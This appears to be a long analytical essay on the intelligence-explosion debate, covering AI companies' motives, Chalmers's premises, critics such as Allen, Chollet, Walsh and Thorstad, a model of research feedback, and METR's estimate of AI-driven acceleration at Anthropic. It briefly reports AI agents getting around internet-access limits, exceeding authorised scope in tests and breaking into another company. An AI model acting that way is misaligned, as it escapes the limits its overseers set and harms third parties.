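By this standard, a call for all developers to slow down counts for little. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later, in *When AI builds itself*, the company warned that AI might come to build its own successors and offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The State of Brand, a marketing trade site, called this "the cheapest kind of safety pledge", because the systems for verifying such a pause don't exist and might take more than a decade to build.

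The timing of Anthropic's warnings looks suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it seems. The company announced a funding round in May and sold shares in November, so almost anything it published that year came shortly before or after it sought money. To show that fundraising motivated the warnings, a critic would have to compare them with what the same people wrote when they were not raising funds.

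In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make them safe. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's draft prospectus, in which the company says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports. Thezvi found that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, the day before it announced a price range for its shares.

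Anthropic can reasonably reply that if one careful company slows down alone, a less careful one may take the lead. It also promoted the November models mainly for their lower cost and higher speed, whereas Amodei had asked for slower growth in capabilities. But a cynical company would offer the same defence, so this behaviour doesn't show whether Anthropic is cynical.

OpenAI gave up more. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised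 scope in internal tests.

A critic can explain all of this without assuming belief in an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had lawsuits and regulators to worry about because its agents had broken into another company. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and a manufacturer that holds back a defective product is protecting its customers and its reputation.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a two-week pause could pay for itself even if nobody in the company believed in the danger. According to thezvi, its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before. If that growth had come two weeks later, revenue would have been about 5.5 per cent lower, a loss of about $0.9 billion. But if a reputation for caution had raised its share price by 2 per cent, the November offering would have brought in another $1.6 billion.

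The critic's explanation of the Astra decision is probably right but limited. OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved in tests, and a company could do that even if it thought an intelligence explosion was impossible. But the decision counts against the cruder view that these companies will sell any model and only pretend to test it.

Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for warnings from individual employees. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, about ten weeks before they would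 have been trading on the Nasdaq. A sales strategy doesn't explain why he gave up that money. Employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" risked less, since they could keep their jobs. Neither the resignation nor the letter shows what the executives believe, and people can sincerely believe something false.

If a critic treats every warning as advertising and every pause as publicity, nothing a company does could refute the charge of hype. The critic should therefore say in advance what would count as evidence against it. One good candidate is a company holding back a reliable, profitable model for many months while a rival sells something comparable. Another is a company announcing, just before raising money, that self-improvement is going more slowly than it had predicted.

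Amodei has made the first of these easier to check. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and that the company would not give in to business pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* does not quote him making this conditional on what rivals do. The critics' charge of hype can also be tested, and internal messages in which executives mocked their own forecasts would prove it far better than any amount of suspicious timing.

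### What a motive leaves untouched

A drug company's wish for its new drug to work doesn't show that the drug is useless, but it is a reason for regulators to require trials under rules the company can't bend. AI companies' claims should be treated the same way. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's statements that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's new code and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic chose what to count, did the counting, and has reason to want large numbers, so its statements deserve less weight and outside work such as METR's study of Anthropic is more valuable. Once an outsider has properly checked a result, the company's reasons for wanting it no longer affect whether readers should believe it.

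A company's claims also deserve more trust when it has a lot to lose by lying. Altman risks little by calling the present a singularity on a podcast, since nobody can prove him wrong. Anthropic's revenue figures appear in a document that investors can sue over, so they are good evidence that customers pay for Claude. But customers would pay for a useful model whether or not it could improve itself.

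### The charge of distraction

Some critics worry less about who profits from talk of an intelligence explosion than about the problems it draws attention away from. In a 2017 interview the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity preposterous and said it distracted people from more pressing problems. He expected people to become too dependent on AI tools and to give them too much authority. Timnit Gebru and others have since argued that such talk distracts from biased decisions, underpaid data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

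A recent article in the magazine Persuasion argues that fear of runaway machines could drown out sober discussion of how to regulate AI. In response to a proposal to ban superintelligence, the article asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI that might help design a virus might also help design a vaccine against it, so a ban could block tools that people need.

This is a fair point about the downside of a ban, but it is weaker against Amodei, who asked for a year or two. The author also wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems. Many people who fear an intelligence explosion want something similar, so both concerns support the same law on that issue.

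Researchers can test whether worry about existential risk from AI displaces worry about its immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. Distraction could still happen where time or money is limited, as in a parliament or a foundation.

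Even where talk of an intelligence explosion does distract people from other problems, that doesn't show the hypothesis is false. A week of hearings on the subject is wasted if the chance of an explosion is negligible, but well spent if there is a 10 per cent chance of one within ten years. Dennett was entitled to call the idea a distraction because he thought it preposterous, but that conclusion depended on his judgement and didn't support it.

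Present and future harms have also become harder to separate since 2017. The attack on Hugging Face had a real victim and was caused by AI agents acting outside their developer's control, a problem that critics used to assign to the distant future.

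## The technical argument and which objections reach it

A critic who wants to refute Good's argument has to find a false step in it, whatever leads people to believe in an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he began thinking about the idea in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory.

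### Chalmers's three premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse (the amplification premise).

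It follows that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument gives much less specific dates than Kurzweil did. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. He thinks the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, as in the Turing test, so his argument doesn't depend on whether a simulated brain would feel anything. In 2010 Chalmers said he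 would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The extension premise depends on how engineers reach human-level AI, because some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be taken beyond that level. Sexual reproduction is one such method, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Likewise, simulating an ordinary brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms, and Chalmers expects at least one route to human-level AI to be of this kind.

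Chalmers supports the amplification premise with Good's loop. If an AI surpasses its designers by a certain amount, and each generation from then on can design a successor that surpasses it by at least as much, the sequence will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21 per cent.

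Chalmers deserves credit for stating this assumption, which Good left unstated, but he defends it in only a few sentences. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that lead to an even larger gain in the next generation. His evidence is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

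Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't require it to be. The argument requires only some ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. For the argument to extend to another ability people care about, such as curing diseases, that ability has to rise along with programming, or better programmers have to be able to build systems that have it.

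Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which machines of fixed intelligence design faster chips and then run on them. If each generation takes two years of the machine's own time to double its speed, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on of ordinary time, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers says physics would stop this well short of infinity, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

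### Where Chalmers allows the argument to fail

Chalmers lists three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles would break the loop of self-improvement: humans might already be close to the maximum possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each improvement might be smaller than the last. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. Correlation obstacles would produce machines that are brilliant at programming but ordinary at everything else. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, include wars, shortages of energy or money, laws against building such machines, and a lack of interest in doing so.

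He thought a decision not to go ahead was the most likely defeater, though he was far from sure there would be one. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because a foreign country might then succeed first.

The condition about defeaters makes the conclusion weaker than it looks. Chalmers remarks that most feedback loops in nature eventually slow or stop because resources are limited, and he counts such limits as defeaters. Someone who expects a shortage of chips or electricity to halt the process can therefore accept his whole argument and still predict no explosion. The argument is about what intelligent systems would be capable of, so forecasting what will happen also requires evidence about chips, money and laws.

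The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. By his count, about seven of the commentators were wholehearted sceptics, and only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. He found it a "mild disappointment" that nobody focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the argument's success might depend largely on it. A few commentators came near it. The guest editor, Awret (2012), says in *Introduction* that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander would argue that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as being at least a fixed size. This answers McDermott's complaint about the logic, but the difficulty then lies in the claim that machines will keep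 managing steps of that size.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that tests the argument well. Let a superteacher be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because a pupil's brain can hold only so much. A defender of Good has to explain why designing AI is different. The usual answer is that an AI designer can rebuild the equivalent of the pupil's brain. That removes one limit, but it doesn't show that each improvement in design ability will produce a proportionate improvement in the next system.

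### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* places it in the week of that year's Singularity Summit. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would happen by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

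In "The Singularity Isn't Near", Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that understanding a natural system gets harder as scientists learn more about it. Each discovery reveals further detail, which calls for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the *complexity brake*, and expected it to slow the study of the brain even if computers kept getting faster.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes after compression. This argument is weak because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome's instructions work only inside a living body that grows and learns for years. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity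 Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, did better by pointing out that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it.

The best reply to the complexity brake is that developers have since built large language models from scratch, with no detailed theory of the brain, and still don't fully understand how these systems work. The complexity brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but AI developers didn't have to wait for neuroscience to advance.

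Allen and Greaves disputed when the singularity would happen. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they suppose that this kind of singularity "might one day occur", though only after a very long time. But their brake could also count against the amplification premise. If improving AI demands more and more specialised knowledge at every step, that will slow machines as it slows people.

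### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", François Chollet, then a Google engineer and the creator of the AI software library Keras, argued that a mind is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so no one can raise its intelligence independently of them. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long on the sea floor. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities, and most of what an educated adult can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions that other people made. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into their limits.

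Chollet added that no single person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole might do it, but it has been improving itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Science uses its own results to make better instruments, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear.

Yudkowsky replied at length that December. He argued that humans and chimpanzees evolved in similar surroundings, yet the difference in their brains was enough for humans to reach the moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had announced two months earlier. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go is a much easier case than science because it has fixed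 rules and a clear winner, but the program did show that a machine can sometimes learn a skill without a culture to learn from.

Chalmers had already answered a similar objection from other commentators in 2012. He argued that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Language models have since learned a good deal about human culture by training on text. A company with an AI that is a capable researcher could also run 100,000 copies that share their results, which would resemble a scientific community more than an isolated brain.

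These replies do away with the image of a lone genius in a box, but they don't answer Chollet's point about diminishing returns in science. A community of machines could still get less from each doubling of its effort than from the one before, as he thinks human scientists have.

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, had made a related case in 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum* asked well-known technologists about the singularity. Unlike many critics, he defined it as Good would have, as machines designing machines that become extremely intelligent in a short time. He said this would never happen, arguing that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time. He also argued that a computer that could design faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how fast computers can run, so people would end up in the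 same place a bit sooner.

The first reason is weak because a company has to train a machine only once and can then copy it. The second is right that there must be a limit, but whether the limit prevents an explosion depends on how high it is. There will be no explosion worth the name if the limit is slightly above human intelligence, but if it is a thousand times higher, getting there "a bit sooner" could be what Good predicted.

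The psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He recalled the domed cities and nuclear-powered cars promised in his childhood, and said that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". That was a fair answer to anyone who predicted thinking machines from faster chips alone, and Chalmers agreed that the main bottleneck was software. Pinker's answer is less persuasive now that developers have gained so much by adding computing power to fairly simple learning methods. It also didn't mention machines that design machines.

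### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six reasons for doubt in a 2016 paper, "The Singularity May Never Be Near". He allowed that machines might one day surpass people but denied that an intelligence explosion would have to follow.

Two of Walsh's arguments don't apply to Chalmers's version. Walsh says speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Chalmers agrees, which is why he treats the speed explosion separately. Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a special point at which everything changes. But Chalmers allows that the loop might begin below the human level, with a limited system that happens to be good at improving itself. He uses the human level because humans are the clearest example of a designer that can build AI.

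Walsh's best argument is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A great sprinter may know little about training sprinters. If the same is true of intelligence, machines could become much more intelligent without becoming much better at designing AI, and the proportionality thesis would be false. A defender can reply by restating the thesis in terms of ability at AI research, since machines that get better at AI research by definition get better at designing AI. The defender then has to show that gains in this ability can produce further gains in it, and that they also improve the machines' other abilities.

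Walsh also argues that physics may limit progress, that successive improvements may get smaller, and that some problems are too hard for any likely computer. If a problem's difficulty doubles with each added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items, since two to the power ten is about a thousand. Such problems exist, but engineers seldom need exact solutions to them, and nobody has shown whether designing better AI is one of them.

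### A model of the feedback loop

Whether improvements shrink too fast for an explosion depends on *r*, the returns to research. In the simple model, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, let *E* be cumulative research effort and *A* the efficiency of the software. Then *A* = *E*^*r*, and new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *A*. The timing of the doublings follows in four steps:

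1. To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.
3. The AI workforce is now twice as productive as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is 2, this ratio is about 0.71. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), which comes to about 41 months before rounding. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. (Timing the doublings of *E* instead gives a ratio of 2^(1 − *r*), and the dividing line is again *r* = 1.)

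| *r* | Length of fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 53 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 1,023 years |

In every row, the machines improve themselves recursively and ideas get harder to find, because each doubling needs more research than the one before. When *r* is 2, the difficulty rises by 41 per cent per doubling, while the workforce grows by 100 per cent. The objection that progress gets harder is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion.

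The model can't be right all the way to month 41. With *r* at 2, the tenth doubling would take 16 days and the thirtieth 23 minutes, but developers need weeks or months to train a large model. If no doubling could take less than three months, the doublings would take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, then 3 months each. Growth would then be exponential but still very fast, at sixteenfold a year.

The model also treats thinking as the only input to research. In practice, researchers have to run experiments, which need chips. Suppose that doubling *A* makes research only 1.32 times as fast, because the machines spend much of their time waiting for results. With *r* still at 2, each doubling now takes about 7 per cent *longer* than the last, so this change alone turns an explosion into a slowdown. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*,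 calculates that if every experiment takes a fixed time, a machine that always chooses the best experiment makes progress at most ten times as fast as one that finds the best experiment a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses.

There is also no reason for *r* to stay constant. It might begin at 2 and fall below 1 as software approaches the highest efficiency the chips allow. If that happened after five doublings, AI would become 32 times as efficient in under three years, and then progress would slow.

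Some omissions instead bias the model against an explosion. It leaves out the feedback loops through chip technology and chip production, and it measures efficiency but not quality. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one outstanding researcher would have, so a gain in quality could be worth much more than the same gain in efficiency.

### Benthall and Thorstad on growth

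Nick Bostrom used a similar model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, a system's intelligence increases at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines different kinds of recalcitrance. If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the increase in effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. This corresponds to *r* = 0.5 in the simple model, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

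Benthall then asked how a machine could improve at prediction, which he regards as part of almost every intelligent activity. He took the standard statistical account, in which a reasoner begins with prior beliefs and updates them on data, and found four ways to improve:

- The machine could calculate its updates more accurately, but it can't do better than perfect accuracy.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
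- It could start with better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose these before seeing any data.
- It could collect more or better data, but for this it has to deal with the outside world.

Benthall concluded that a machine can't get far by rewriting its own code and would mainly need more hardware and data. This is a useful corrective to stories in which a program becomes all-powerful overnight by thinking about itself. But the limit matters only if machines are close to it, and Benthall doesn't estimate how close they are. Real systems fall far short of perfect updating, and researchers keep finding algorithms that learn more from the same data on the same chips. An AI that works for a large company can also ask for hardware and data. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. He is unfair to Bostrom in claiming that he doesn't mention rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom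 concedes that improvements to simulated brains may soon meet diminishing returns.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough attack on the growth premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good grounds for expecting long, accelerating growth after that, and he offers five reasons for doubt.

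His first reason is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He recalls a 1960 model that projected accelerating population growth forward and predicted an infinite world population by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. The example is better than it first appears, because the feedback in population growth was real for a long time. It broke down largely because families chose to have fewer children, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater.

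Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold.

His own figures for chips support a reply. At a doubling every two years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little more than four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of one. So in the field that supplies the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, returns would have been high enough for an explosion if chips had been able to do the research. The calculation is rough, since it uses yearly effort in place of cumulative effort and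 leaves out the factories, which chips couldn't build through research alone. But it shows that falling research productivity is compatible with a high *r*.

Thorstad's third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, factories and power stations are hard to speed up, and the smallest features of a chip are not far from the size of atoms. The simple model leaves out both constraints, so these are better objections to it than the one about ideas. Defenders can reply that a tenfold acceleration would still be enormous, and that a software explosion might progress a long way before it needed a new factory.

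His fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

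Chess and Go are poor evidence for this because, under the rating formula, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in those odds. Chalmers had warned that the argument can succeed or fail depending on the scale used to measure intelligence. Weather forecasting is better evidence, since an extra day of useful forecast is one extra day on any sensible scale. The simple model partly avoids the problem by measuring how much research the machines do, but it then depends on the assumption that more research leads to superintelligence.

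Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the opposing case. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate over many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability; some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design a computer. Bostrom's example is no better. He supposed that a system's capacity might double every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, with roughly constant effort, and inferred that recalcitrance falls as systems improve, but the effort behind Moore's law was not constant.

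These criticisms show that two leading defenders did not adequately support their conclusions, but not that the growth premise is false. Thorstad doesn't claim that such growth is impossible, and he admits that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. Most of what he says is consistent with a runaway loop that makes AI researchers thirty times as productive and then dies down.

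### An audit of the objections

The table lists each objection with the premise it challenges. An entry of "none" means that the objection could be right without undermining Chalmers's argument.

| Objection | Premise touched | What it would show if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter: minds are too deep to copy soon (abandoned in 2023) | Equivalence, for dates only | Human-level AI is centuries away |
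| Hofstadter and Kelly: Kurzweil's charts mislead | None | The charts can't date a singularity |
| Kapor: a machine without human experience can't pass as human | Equivalence, if it must match people at everything | Machines fail long, searching conversations |
| Nobody can foresee what superhuman machines would do | None | Confident forecasts of paradise or extinction are unfounded |
| The belief is religious | None | Believers' confidence is poor evidence |
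| The community selects and rewards believers | None | Agreement within the community is poor evidence |
| Companies profit from the claim | None | Outsiders should check what companies say |
| Pinker: processing power is not enough | Equivalence | Faster chips alone won't produce human-level AI |
| Hawkins: training takes time, and computers have limits | Amplification | Progress speeds up for a while, then levels off |
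| Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake | Equivalence, for dates; amplification if it also slows machines | No human-level AI by 2045 |
| Walsh: six arguments | Mainly amplification | Machines could surpass people without an explosion |
| Chollet: intelligence depends on environment and culture | Amplification | AI improves at the pace of civilisation as a whole |
| Benthall: recalcitrance rises with intelligence | Amplification | Software can't explode without more hardware and data |
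| Thorstad: the growth assumption lacks support | Amplification | Nobody is entitled to much confidence in a long explosion |

The best-known objections do worst in this table, mostly because Hofstadter and Kapor were answering Kurzweil. He offered the public rising curves, a date and a way to live forever, and they replied to those claims. They had no duty to construct a better argument for him, but their criticisms of his charts do not address Good's argument.

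The proponents have less excuse, because the growth premise was their own. Good wrote "unquestionably" and gave no reason, Chalmers pointed to the example of Turing, and Bostrom pointed to Moore's law. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" did treat the returns on self-improvement as the central open question, though he had no good way to measure them. More recently, as Thorstad acknowledges, Tom Davidson and David Roodman have built falling research productivity into their models of explosive growth. Pointing out that ideas get harder to find doesn't answer these models, because they already account for that. A critic has to argue that ideas get harder to find fast enough, or that the need for experiments and factories slows the machines enough, to make each doubling take longer than the last.

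## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In both Chalmers's argument and the feedback model, an intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI to speed up the next one by enough. For most of the debate's history, nobody could measure this because AI did almost no AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. The estimate is uncertain, and a doubled pace is not yet an explosion, but it is the best outside evidence so far that this feedback loop exists in a real company.

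### Why simple measurements mislead

The simplest method is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey about work around March 2026, AI users reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it. METR warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions like this accurately, and its 2025 experiment supports that warning. It let 16 experienced open-source programmers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on those tasks, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

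A randomised trial avoids that problem, but it needs people who will work without AI. In a February progress report, METR (2026) says newer tools seem to speed programmers up, but that its trial no longer gives a reliable figure because some programmers declined to take part and others kept some of their work out of the study. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest. This selection effect gets worse as AI improves, since the people who benefit most from it have the most to lose by working without it.

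Counting code gives a more objective measure. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to estimate the effect on research as a whole, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

A standard economic model shows how a figure of that size can arise. If coding is a share *s* of research inputs and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^*s*. Output doubles if coding is a third of the inputs and grows 2.8 times if it is half. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new lines were padding, the same shares would give multipliers of 1.6 and 2. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

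Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models. The figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 per cent faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or smaller, if they spend much of the saved time checking AI's output.

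### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to measure the results of AI's help rather than the help itself. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

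Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The second trend rises 1.9 times as steeply, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

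The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's published documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of about 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says he thinks the internal scores rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though he concedes that one could still argue this from public models alone.

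METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, allows a wider range than the confidence interval. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR first checked whether the acceleration came from computing power, the most obvious alternative to AI. A company that suddenly trains much larger models will get better ones without changing how it does research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had raised this possibility when Mythos appeared. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Such an increase brings future gains forward but can't be repeated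 every few months. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR then guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and it could not compare Anthropic with a similar company working without AI. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they could hardly have provided evidence against it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had claimed a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because individual output doesn't measure how fast the company as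 a whole is moving.

Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It therefore measured people and machines improving machines together, which is some way short of Good's machine designing its own successor.

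### What could make the figure wrong

The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR worries the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones, whose goals are harder to define. AI research contains both kinds. It is easy to check whether a training program runs faster, but harder to check whether a researcher has picked the right one of ten directions to spend a year on. A company could therefore double its pace on the first kind of task while hardly improving at the second.

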